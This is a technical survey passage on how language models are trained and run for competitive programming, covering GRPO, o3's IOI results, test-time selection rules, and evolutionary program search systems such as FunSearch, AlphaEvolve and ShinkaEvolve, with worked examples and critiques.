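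The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer's reward with the average for all answers to the same problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one an advantage of −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.) The method adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in correct answers more probable and those in incorrect answers less probable, while limiting the size of each step.

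Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that an equals sign in a 3,000-token derivation gets as much credit as the step that decided the argument. But over many thousands of answers, steps that often lead to correct programs gain more credit than steps that appear equally in good and bad ones. Because the reward depends only on the final program, the model can learn useful habits, such as testing an approach before committing to it, without anyone specifying them.

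Ideas that the model rarely samples are still hard to reinforce. When all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, as *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) notes. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, about 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one. If the chance is one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 does. The model may still learn to solve such a problem by practising on easier problems that need related steps.

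Researchers have several ways to get more information out of failures. *PaCoRe* (2026) reports that rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed worked significantly better than an all-or-nothing reward. They can also reward intermediate steps by having the model complete the answer many times from each step and counting how often it is correct, but this takes a lot of computation. In a small experiment on mathematics problems, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* found that these completions took up 91% of all generated tokens. For the same number of tokens, rewarding only the final answer allowed 584 updates to the model instead of 50.

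Another approach is to train a model to judge programs before training it to write them. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a ByteDance model about 160,000 candidate programs and rewarded it for correctly predicting whether each would pass its tests. After further training on writing programs, the model solved about 38% of 456 hard contest problems, compared with 33% for a model that had skipped the judging stage and produced reasoning of similar length.

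Training a model to imitate a stronger one can improve it more than reinforcement learning does. Ficek and colleagues first trained their model on 1.2 million worked answers from a stronger model, which raised its score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points. Reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 percentage points. When they applied 30 steps of reinforcement learning to the original model instead, its score rose to 24.9%. These results come from short training runs and cannot show what much larger ones achieve. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

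### Hand-written selection rules and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two reasoning models on the 2024 IOI. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Most problems consist of subtasks with different input limits, so a slow but correct program can earn some of the points.

The first system, o1-ioi, used a version of OpenAI's o1 model with extra training on programming and relied on an elaborate, human-designed selection procedure. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, generated 256 random test inputs, and clustered the programs by their outputs, much as AlphaCode had. It then ranked the clusters using a learned scoring model, failures on the example tests, and errors on the generated tests. OpenAI tuned the ranking weights by simulating earlier years' contests. The system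 submitted programs for the hardest subtasks first and used the solution to any solved subtask to rule out candidates for harder ones.

For o3, OpenAI wrote almost no selection rules. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

| System | Submissions per problem | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random selection | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-written selection | 50 | 213 |
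| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, most computation | 50 | 395.64 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. The hand-written rules added 57 points to o1-ioi's score, but the system had written programs worth another 149 points that the rules did not select. OpenAI's o3 scored higher with at most about a tenth as many candidate programs.

On Codeforces problems, o1-ioi reached a rating of 1,807 without selection rules, 2,092 when it discarded programs that failed the example tests, and 2,214 with the full procedure. An early version of o3 reached 2,724. OpenAI's figures come from the same set of contests, but ratings from different studies are hard to compare. *When Elo Lies* (2026) found that the order of submissions, the choice of contests and chance could shift a model's rating by more than 1,100 points.

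During its working, o3 often wrote a second program that solved the problem by brute force, ran both programs on small random inputs, and compared the answers. The brute-force program would be too slow for the contest, but it is easy to write and hard to get wrong. For Two Sum, such a check could look like this:

```python
import random
from itertools import combinations

def find_mistake(candidate):
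    for _ in range(1000):
        numbers = [random.randint(1, 9) for _ in range(4)]
        target = random.randint(2, 18)
        pairs = [(i, j) for i, j in combinations(range(4), 2)
                 if numbers[i] + numbers[j] == target]
        if len(pairs) == 1 and candidate(numbers, target) != pairs[0]:
            return numbers, target
```

The correct hash-table program passes. The faulty version that stores each number before looking for its partner will almost certainly fail within 1,000 trials, and the function then returns the list and target that exposed the mistake. The check cannot show that a program is fast enough, and it misses errors that occur only on large inputs.

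OpenAI reports that o3 developed this strategy through reinforcement learning, without being programmed to use it. Competitive programmers have long used the same technique, however, so o3 may have learned it from human writing, and reinforcement learning may only have made it a habit. The technique helps a model reject bad algorithms rather than think of good ones, although ruling out wrong ideas quickly leaves more time to try others.

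The comparison does not show that selection rules are useless, because OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi and did not test o3 with o1-ioi's rules. Later systems with hand-designed selection have outperformed their models alone.

### More attempts need better selection

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses on a problem after training. The model can use it to reason for longer, make several attempts in parallel, or revise earlier attempts.

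Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, measured how much parallel attempts helped OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 IOI. Their system clustered the programs by behaviour, then had the model compare programs from different clusters in pairs, and ranked the clusters by their number of wins. With the usual limit of 50 submissions, the score rose from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, just above the gold threshold. The same 5,000 programs gave very different scores under other selection rules:

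| Selection rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest working | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Agreement with the most common outputs | 314.22 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 446.75 |

AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest clusters did no better than chance. On hard problems, correct programs are rare, and many wrong programs can share the same plausible mistake. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning, which is close to what OpenAI did with o3, did worse than chance here, although it helped within a cluster. Generating the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and comparing them took about as many more.

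Selecting a correct program from the candidates is sometimes much easier. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) examined 457 sets of candidate programs that each contained at least one correct program. Selecting with the help of the public example tests led to a correct submission in 453 of them. For the model GLM-5, this method succeeded in 87 of 88 sets, whereas asking a model to judge the candidates originally succeeded in only 55.

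Well-chosen new inputs can distinguish candidate programs when the example tests cannot. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to examine two programs, run them, and search for a valid input on which their outputs differ. They then ran all the candidates on such inputs and chose by majority vote, selecting the program whose output most often matched the majority's. On OJBench, a set of 232 hard contest problems, a Qwen model solved 37.1% when the researchers picked one of its programs at random. With 64 candidates per problem, majority voting raised this to 44.2% on random inputs and 48.6% on inputs from the trained model.

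### Longer working and repeated revision

Zhang and colleagues found that, during reinforcement learning, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the average length of the model's reasoning, so each doubling of length added about the same number of percentage points over the range they tested. But a standard language model's attention mechanism relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length. With answers of about 100,000 tokens, one training step took around four hours on 256 processors.

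They therefore divided the work into shorter pieces. The model writes a program and then judges it eight times independently, by reasoning about it without running any tests. If all eight verdicts are favourable, it stops. Otherwise it revises the program using one of the unfavourable verdicts, for up to 16 rounds. Several such threads can run in parallel, and the system submits the program with the most favourable verdicts.

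| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel answers | 160,000 | 45% |
| Repeated revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| Repeated revision | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads with up to 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision used tokens more efficiently than parallel answers because each attempt could correct a specific error in the last one. But it levelled off at about 55%, and the final 6 percentage points took 15 times as many tokens. Independent threads can try different approaches, whereas a single thread may keep repairing a program based on the wrong idea.

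The system would also have solved more problems if it had been better at choosing among its answers. In a test with eight parallel answers and no revision, at least one program was correct for about 54% of the problems, but the system chose a correct one for only 48%.

In a contest, a system can also use the official scores to improve its programs. Ficek and colleagues' system writes up to 200 programs per round, submits ten that behave differently, and puts their subtask scores and three of the programs into the prompt for the next round. On the 2025 IOI, five rounds raised the score of the larger of their two models from 343.9 to 502.0 points. The gains were smaller on university contest problems, where the judges report only whether a program is fully correct. The average number solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6 out of 12 and stopped improving after two rounds.

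Ficek and colleagues used a faster but less accurate model for the 2026 IOI, where a version of this system outscored every human contestant. Storing the model's parameters with less precision cut its single-answer score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, but let it generate text 3.7 times as fast. They judged that the extra attempts this allowed would outweigh the lost accuracy. The system had the same time limit as the students but vastly more computation, using up to 760 processors.

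### Small harnesses

The software that runs a model, manages its attempts and gives it tools is often called a harness, and a few of its settings can greatly affect the model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that kept the model's earlier working available to it and another that condensed its history when it became too long. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games, so the gain may not be as large in algorithm design, but a model working for hours on a programming problem also needs to keep track of what it has tried.

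OpenAI entered a model in the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, with what its researcher Borys Minaiev called a small harness for using more test-time compute. Minaiev said in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* that the system had usually solved every problem from earlier contests in under an hour. This time, it had not solved two of the five problems after two hours and several failed attempts. It solved one of them after about three hours and the other later, without internet access. Competitive programmer Psyho commented that such systems were no longer limited to either finding a solution quickly or being completely helpless.

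## Improving programs by evolutionary search

Evolutionary program search keeps a store of scored programs instead of revising a single one. In each round, a language model rewrites one of the better programs, the evaluator scores the result, and the new program joins the store. The method suits problems whose solutions can be scored, because later rounds can build on even small improvements. It has found better algorithms than people had for some well-studied problems. But people decided what the model could change and how to score the results, and researchers disagree about how much the evolution adds.

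### One round of the loop

For the travelling salesman problem, a user could start with this program:

```python
def round_trip(cities):
    route, left = [cities[0]], set(cities[1:])
    while left:
        best = max(left, key=lambda c: priority(route[-1], c, left))
        route.append(best)
        left.remove(best)
    return route

# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def priority(here, city, left):
    return -distance(here, city)
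# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

The program always goes next to the city with the highest priority. Since the priority is minus the distance, it begins as the nearest-neighbour heuristic. The two comments, in the form that AlphaEvolve uses, mark the part that the model may change. The user also writes an evaluator, which could run the program on 100 maps and return minus the average length of its trips. The search then repeats the following steps:

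```python
store = [(start, evaluate(start))]
for _ in range(rounds):
    parent, examples = choose(store)
    prompt = build_prompt(parent, examples)   # code, scores, instructions
    edit = model(prompt)
    child = apply_edit(parent, edit)
    score = evaluate(child)
    if score is not None:                     # it ran and gave a valid answer
        store.append((child, score))
```

In one round, the model might add a priority bonus for cities that are far from all other unvisited ones, so that the route visits them while it is nearby. If the trips get shorter, the new program is likely to become a parent, and later edits may adjust or replace the bonus.

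Older evolutionary methods changed programs at random, using a list of permitted changes that people had to design for each problem. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that a language model needs no such list because it has learned common patterns from human code. The starting program still restricts the search. Unless the model fits an entirely different algorithm into the priority function, this program will always choose one city at a time and never go back to fix two legs that cross.

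The rule for choosing parents has to balance improving the best program against trying others. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that gives each program the weight

σ(λ · (F − median score)) · 1 / (1 + N)

where F is the program's score, N is the number of children it already has, and λ sets how much the score matters. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The chance of selection is proportional to the weight. With λ = 1 and three programs in the store, the rule works out as follows:

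| Program | Score | Children | Score factor | 1/(1 + N) | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 19% |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 55% |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 26% |

Program A has the highest score, but the search has already edited it nine times, so program B is now the most likely parent. AlphaGo Zero's search uses the same factor, 1/(1 + N), to favour moves it has rarely tried.

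### Keeping several ideas in play

A new approach often scores worse at first than a polished version of an old one. If all programs compete in one pool, the prompts given to the model soon contain only variations on the early top scorer.

FunSearch, the system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, divides its programs into separate subpopulations called islands. Every island starts with a copy of the same program, and each prompt uses programs from only one island, so new programs compete only with others on their island. Every four hours, FunSearch deletes the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A strong program can still spread to all the islands, but this usually takes several resets, which leaves hours for different approaches to develop on the others.

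Within an island, FunSearch groups together programs whose scores match on every test input. It first picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score, and then picks a program from that group, favouring shorter ones. Near-copies with identical scores therefore share one group's chance of being picked, however many there are. T starts high, which weakens the influence of the score. It falls as the island fills up, then returns to its starting value.

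AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts solutions into cells by features such as length and keeps the best one in each cell. A short program is then kept if it outscores the other short programs, even if a long one scores higher.

ShinkaEvolve also checks whether new programs are near-copies of existing ones before running them. It converts the editable code into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares this list with those of the other programs on the island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. In Lange and colleagues' tests, rejecting near-copies improved the results substantially, but adding the language model's judgement helped little.

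### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Three points lie on a line when they add up to zero in every coordinate, modulo 3. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, there are 6,561 points, which form far too many collections to check.

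Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a program much like the one for round trips. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority, skipping any that would complete a line. They also wrote the evaluator, which counts the points. The model wrote only the priority function, which started as a constant. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third version for the model to complete. The researchers used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code, without training it further. They chose a fast model over a better one because the search needed about a million samples.

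FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any found before, but only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, a team that stopped after ten runs would have missed the result about three times in four. Peran and colleagues cite the success rate as part of a reproducibility crisis and want the distribution of results reported for open systems, not just the best case. The distribution matters for estimating how much computation the method needs and for comparing it with other methods. The cap set itself can be trusted, since a computer can easily check that no three of the 512 points lie on a line. FunSearch was more reliable on other problems.

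One of those problems was how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the nth root of c_n approaches a limit, called the capacity. Mathematicians had shown that it was at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. All of FunSearch's runs improved the lower bound, and the best raised it to 2.2184. The researchers read the model's winning program and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four symmetric groups of three. They then restricted the search to solutions with this kind of symmetry, which made it feasible to search in higher dimensions and raised the bound to 2.2202.

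### A human backbone for Hash Code

Hash Code was a Google programming contest for teams of two to four people, with score-based problems such as scheduling a fleet of self-driving cars. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) applied FunSearch to all eight online qualification rounds, from 2015 to 2022.

The researchers wrote a program for each problem, which they call a backbone. It read the input, built a solution step by step and computed the solution's score, usually in around 200 lines of Python. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote only the function that ranked the possible next steps. The prompt contained the backbone's code and earlier versions of the function, but no description of the contest problem. The researchers also revised the backbone when the results gave them reason to.

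| Problem | Starting function | After two hours | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in a data centre (2015) | 348 | 405 | 413 |
| Self-driving cars, one input (2018) | 3,528,556 | 11,739,630 | 12,296,845 |
| Traffic lights, one input (2021) | 1,019,868 | 1,463,336 | 1,465,888 |

The self-driving car problem shows where such gains can come from. The starting function gave each car the first ride on the list that it could complete. After two hours, the evolved function chose the closest one and allowed cars to arrive early and wait, which more than tripled the score. This is the nearest-neighbour heuristic again, so the search had mostly supplied what the researchers had left out of the starting function. The final version raised the score another 5% using a long formula with many tuned constants. One line in that version has no effect because it compares two numbers where it was evidently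 meant to add them.

The backbones alone never reached the top percentile or qualified for the finals. With evolved functions, they reached the top percentile in all eight rounds and outscored the first-placed team in five. With only two hours of search, they would have qualified for the finals in six. The human-written backbones contributed more in some rounds than in others, since the 2018 backbone started below the 20th percentile and the 2022 one above the 90th.

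Gemini may have seen Hash Code solutions in its training data. To rule this out, Veličković and colleagues also tried a problem from an AtCoder contest held after the model's release. They estimated that their program would have finished between 9th and 17th.

### AlphaEvolve edits whole files

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger models and far fewer restrictions. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

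| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Editable code | One function of up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores | One | Several |

AlphaEvolve got most of its ideas from a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and fewer but better ones from the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro. The models wrote each edit as a passage to find and the text to replace it with, so they didn't have to copy out a long file to change three lines. AlphaEvolve ran new programs on easy tests first, and ran only the promising ones on more demanding tests. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often helped even when only one of them mattered. They suggest that programs that excel in different ways give the models more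 varied examples to work from.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve used the same tensor description as AlphaTensor, but instead of playing a game, it evolved a program that searches for the multiplications. The starting program was a standard numerical method that gradually adjusts the entries of the vectors u, v and w until the sum of their outer products matches the tensor. The evaluator recorded the smallest number of multiplications each version achieved and how often it succeeded from different random starts. It rounded all the entries to the nearest whole or half number so that a successful method was exact.

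In one example from Novikov and colleagues, a chain of 15 edits added random noise, penalties for entries that were far from whole or half numbers, and a schedule for changing these penalties during the search. The evolved programs improved on the best known method for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. Multiplying a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 6 matrix, for example, took 90 multiplications instead of 93. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

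### Was 48 a first?

The most famous of the 14 improvements was a method for multiplying 4 by 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice. Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement in 56 years. However, Shmuel Winograd had shown how to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications in 1968, a year before Strassen's method appeared. He used the identity

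x1·y1 + x2·y2 = (x1 + y2)·(x2 + y1) − x1·x2 − y1·y2

Each entry of the product is a sum of four terms, or two pairs, and each pair takes one multiplication, so the 16 entries take 32. The products x1·x2 involve only a row of the first matrix, so they can be computed once and reused. They take two multiplications for each of the four rows, or eight in all. The four columns of the second matrix take another eight, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman soon reduced this to 46, and *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) improved on his method for some matrices with odd dimensions.

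These methods all require that the order of multiplication not matter. Expanding the brackets above gives y2·x2, whereas the left-hand side has x2·y2. These are equal for numbers but generally not for blocks of a larger matrix, so one cannot apply Winograd's method again inside each block. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's both keep the order, which is why they also speed up the multiplication of large matrices. Novikov and colleagues mention the earlier methods and make this distinction in a footnote. Their claim is correct for methods that work on blocks. Applying the new method repeatedly lowers the exponent of the running time from about 2.807 to 2.792. Mathematicians already had methods with even lower exponents, though not from 4 by 4 blocks.

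AlphaEvolve's version also needed complex numbers. One complex multiplication takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so the method saved nothing on a single 4 by 4 matrix of real numbers. In June 2025, Dumas and Pernet, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed this restriction by transforming AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one whose coefficients are all fractions. The new method works in every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, for which AlphaTensor had already found a method with 47 multiplications. In 2026, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* presented a version with better numerical accuracy.

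### Savings at Google and later uses

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are half idle wastes the rest of its capacity. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

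−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to least when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use both resources evenly. A machine with shares of 0.2 and 0.2 scores −2.4, while one with 0.1 and 0.3 scores about −3.7. According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

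The problem was well suited to evolutionary search. Google's scheduler had already excluded every machine that could not run the job, so no rule could produce an invalid schedule, and a simulator based on past workloads scored each rule.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications on Google's chips. This made an important component of Gemini's training 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. Peran and colleagues object that outsiders cannot check these production results, because they depend on Google's private systems.

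Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve on many more problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and reports that another team used it to prove new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to tasks such as the travelling salesman problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied it to code that computes with encrypted data on Google's chips. In that project, a programmer still had to provide expert instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator.

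Defining the problem and how to score solutions can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their problems and working out which scores would lead the system to valid solutions.

### Open-source versions and their cost

OpenEvolve, released by Asankhaya Sharma in 2025, is an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. It takes a starting program with marked parts, an evaluator and a number of rounds. Its only subject knowledge comes from the user's prompt. Lou, Luo and Meng (2026) built on it in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* to improve an algorithm that divides a map into regions with different statistical patterns. They added a second loop that looked up relevant geographical knowledge for each prompt. The evolved algorithm beat the starting algorithm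 and four classical methods.

ShinkaEvolve aims to get good results from fewer programs. It can call several companies' models, and it gradually shifts its calls towards the models whose edits have most improved the programs they started from. Lange and colleagues tested it on packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. After only 150 rounds, it beat AlphaEvolve's result very slightly, with a sum of 2.63598 compared with 2.63586. The run cost about $12, according to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026).

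ShinkaEvolve improved another system's programs for ten AtCoder optimisation problems by an average of about 2.3%. Lange and colleagues observed that the new programs used algorithms similar to the original ones and could be overfitting to their starting point.

The cost of reaching a given result with ShinkaEvolve or OpenEvolve depends on the model and the number of rounds, so it is hard to say which is cheaper. *CodeEvolve* (2025) ran both with matched budgets, but mainly to compare them with its own system, which beat them on six of nine problems.

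Evolutionary search can also raise a program's public score while making it perform worse on hidden inputs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) ran several systems for 100 rounds per task and then retested their AtCoder programs on hidden inputs. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes raised its rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its rating by 1,610 despite raising its public score.

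### Do simpler methods work as well?

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether the elaborate rules for choosing and storing programs are necessary. Two of the three researchers had ties to Sakana AI, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs, so the test was not run by opponents of ShinkaEvolve.

One study compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, and asks for another batch. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, with a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

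Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows four of the nine. The first two are bounds from mathematical analysis. The kissing number is the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one at the same time, here in 11 dimensions.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
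|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

The simple methods did even better on ten AtCoder optimisation problems, where each method generated 50 programs. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten.

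Human choices outside the loop made a larger difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and advice on where to put the large circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its record in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the test had all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from search alone.

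Developers' own tests do show a benefit from evolution. When Novikov and colleagues made AlphaEvolve edit the original program every time, its average result over three runs was worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. When Lange and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, always editing the best program worked well at first but soon stopped producing improvements, while the system's weighted choice of which program to edit kept making progress.

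These findings are compatible with much of the objection. Sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs and leaves out only selection by score, so its success is stronger evidence against complicated selection rules than against reusing programs. Novikov and colleagues' other tests support the emphasis on the search space, since AlphaEvolve did worse when it could edit only one part of the matrix program and when its prompts left out information about the problem.

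Simple methods might not do as well on the hardest problems. Gideoni and colleagues did not test matrix multiplication, and they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. On the kissing number, none of their methods came close to AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. They expect their conclusions to hold for larger budgets too, and cite a 2026 study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which experiments cost hundreds of dollars each. In that study, a very simple system competed well with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open mathematical statements.

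### What the edits change

A final score doesn't show whether a run found a new structure or just better constants. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore recorded every edit in 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 tasks. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels mostly agreed with a person's on a sample of 200.

The most common edits tuned numerical constants. Structural changes were less common but had about 1.6 times the odds of improving the score, and edits that added an outside software library had about 3.6 times the odds.

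To see how much tuning contributed, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their constants, using Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning numbers in few trials. After only 24 evaluations, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. In one run, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of that run scored 0.886. On such problems, it may be more efficient to stop the evolution early and tune the constants with an ordinary optimiser.

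The best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical problems, and only four on the AtCoder problems. Most of the other edits in a run led to no improvement.

Luck only partly explains the improvements. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score in a run, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the prompt that had produced it ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score.

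The systems also added back code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines that earlier edits in the same chain had deleted, often only about five rounds before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The model cannot tell from a parent program and its score which lines the search has already deleted.

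## What the search remembers

A basic evolutionary loop stores programs and their scores, but not the idea behind an edit or the reason it helped. A model may therefore retry a failed idea, or keep refining one that no longer brings improvement. Researchers have tried to fix this by storing ideas in plain language, by making the model state a hypothesis before each change, and by training the model during the search. Training has the strongest evidence, but it requires a model whose parameters researchers can change and a problem that gives partial scores.

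### Strategies in plain language

In *SEAEVO*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) attached a written strategy to every stored program. SeaEvo runs on top of an existing system such as ShinkaEvolve or OpenEvolve, which still chooses the parent program and scores the result. In each round, the model reads the parent, along with the strategies and scores of two other programs. It identifies the parent's weakness, writes a short strategy for fixing it, and then writes the code.

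To pick the two other programs, SeaEvo groups all stored programs into five clusters by strategy. Two route-finding programs that both repair crossing legs would usually land in the same cluster, even if they shared no lines of code. SeaEvo picks one program from the parent's cluster and the other from a different cluster chosen at random. Within a cluster, it favors programs that solve test cases the parent fails, even if their overall scores are low.

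Every ten rounds, the model also reads the stored strategies with their scores and lists which directions are working, which have stopped improving, and which are barely explored. This summary goes into later prompts until the next update. In about one round in five, SeaEvo skips these steps and the underlying system edits the program as usual.

Across four problems in managing computer systems, SeaEvo raised average scores by 20.6% compared with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve alone. Much of that gain comes from one lucky run on Prism, the problem of placing AI models on graphics processors (GPUs) without overloading any GPU's memory. ShinkaEvolve averaged 26.3 on Prism and SeaEvo averaged 43.6, but one of SeaEvo's three runs scored 78.0 while the other two averaged 26.4. Without that run, the overall gain would be about 12%. Three further runs scored 26.3, 29.8 and 42.9, so large jumps on Prism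 are uncommon but not unique to the lucky run.

For the first 60 rounds of the lucky run, the programs moved one model at a time or swapped two, and their scores stayed near 26. In its periodic summaries, the language model noted that scores were stuck because the programs could not move a model off an overloaded GPU when its neighbours were nearly full too. It recommended removing 10% to 20% of the models from the most loaded GPUs at once and then reinserting them. A program that did this scored 78.0 in round 64. The summary had prompted a switch to a well-known technique, large neighbourhood search, rather than a new idea. Scores in later rounds fell back to about 26.

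The summaries also accounted for most of the improvement when Luo and colleagues tested SeaEvo's parts separately on a transaction-scheduling problem. The average score was 3,541 with no parts, 3,881 with the summaries alone and 3,886 with all the parts. On circle packing, using all the parts was clearly better than using the summaries alone, with scores of 2.630 and 2.563, compared with 2.502 for no parts.

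Strategies are shorter than code, and SeaEvo cut the cost of model calls by 18% to 42% on two tasks. But in tests of its separate parts, turning them all on raised the cost by about a third, to around $0.70 per run. SeaEvo can also reduce variety, because the model may misjudge a promising direction and steer the search away from it too early.

### Learning which ideas to avoid

*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that identifies useful ideas by counting concepts in past programs instead of having the model judge which ideas work. The model lists the concepts each new program uses and places them in a tree, with general concepts above more specific ones. The search splits the stored programs into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and estimates how common each concept is in each group. It then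 favours parent programs whose combination of concepts is more probable in the high-scoring group than in the low-scoring one.

Suppose that 8 of 10 good route-finding programs repair crossing legs, compared with 2 of 10 bad ones, and that 1 good program and 5 bad ones shuffle the route at random. If neither concept is a special case of the other, the method multiplies their ratios:

| Repairs crossings | Shuffles | Good group ÷ bad group | Weight |
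|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | (0.8/0.2) · (0.9/0.5) | 7.2 |
| Yes | Yes | (0.8/0.2) · (0.1/0.5) | 0.8 |
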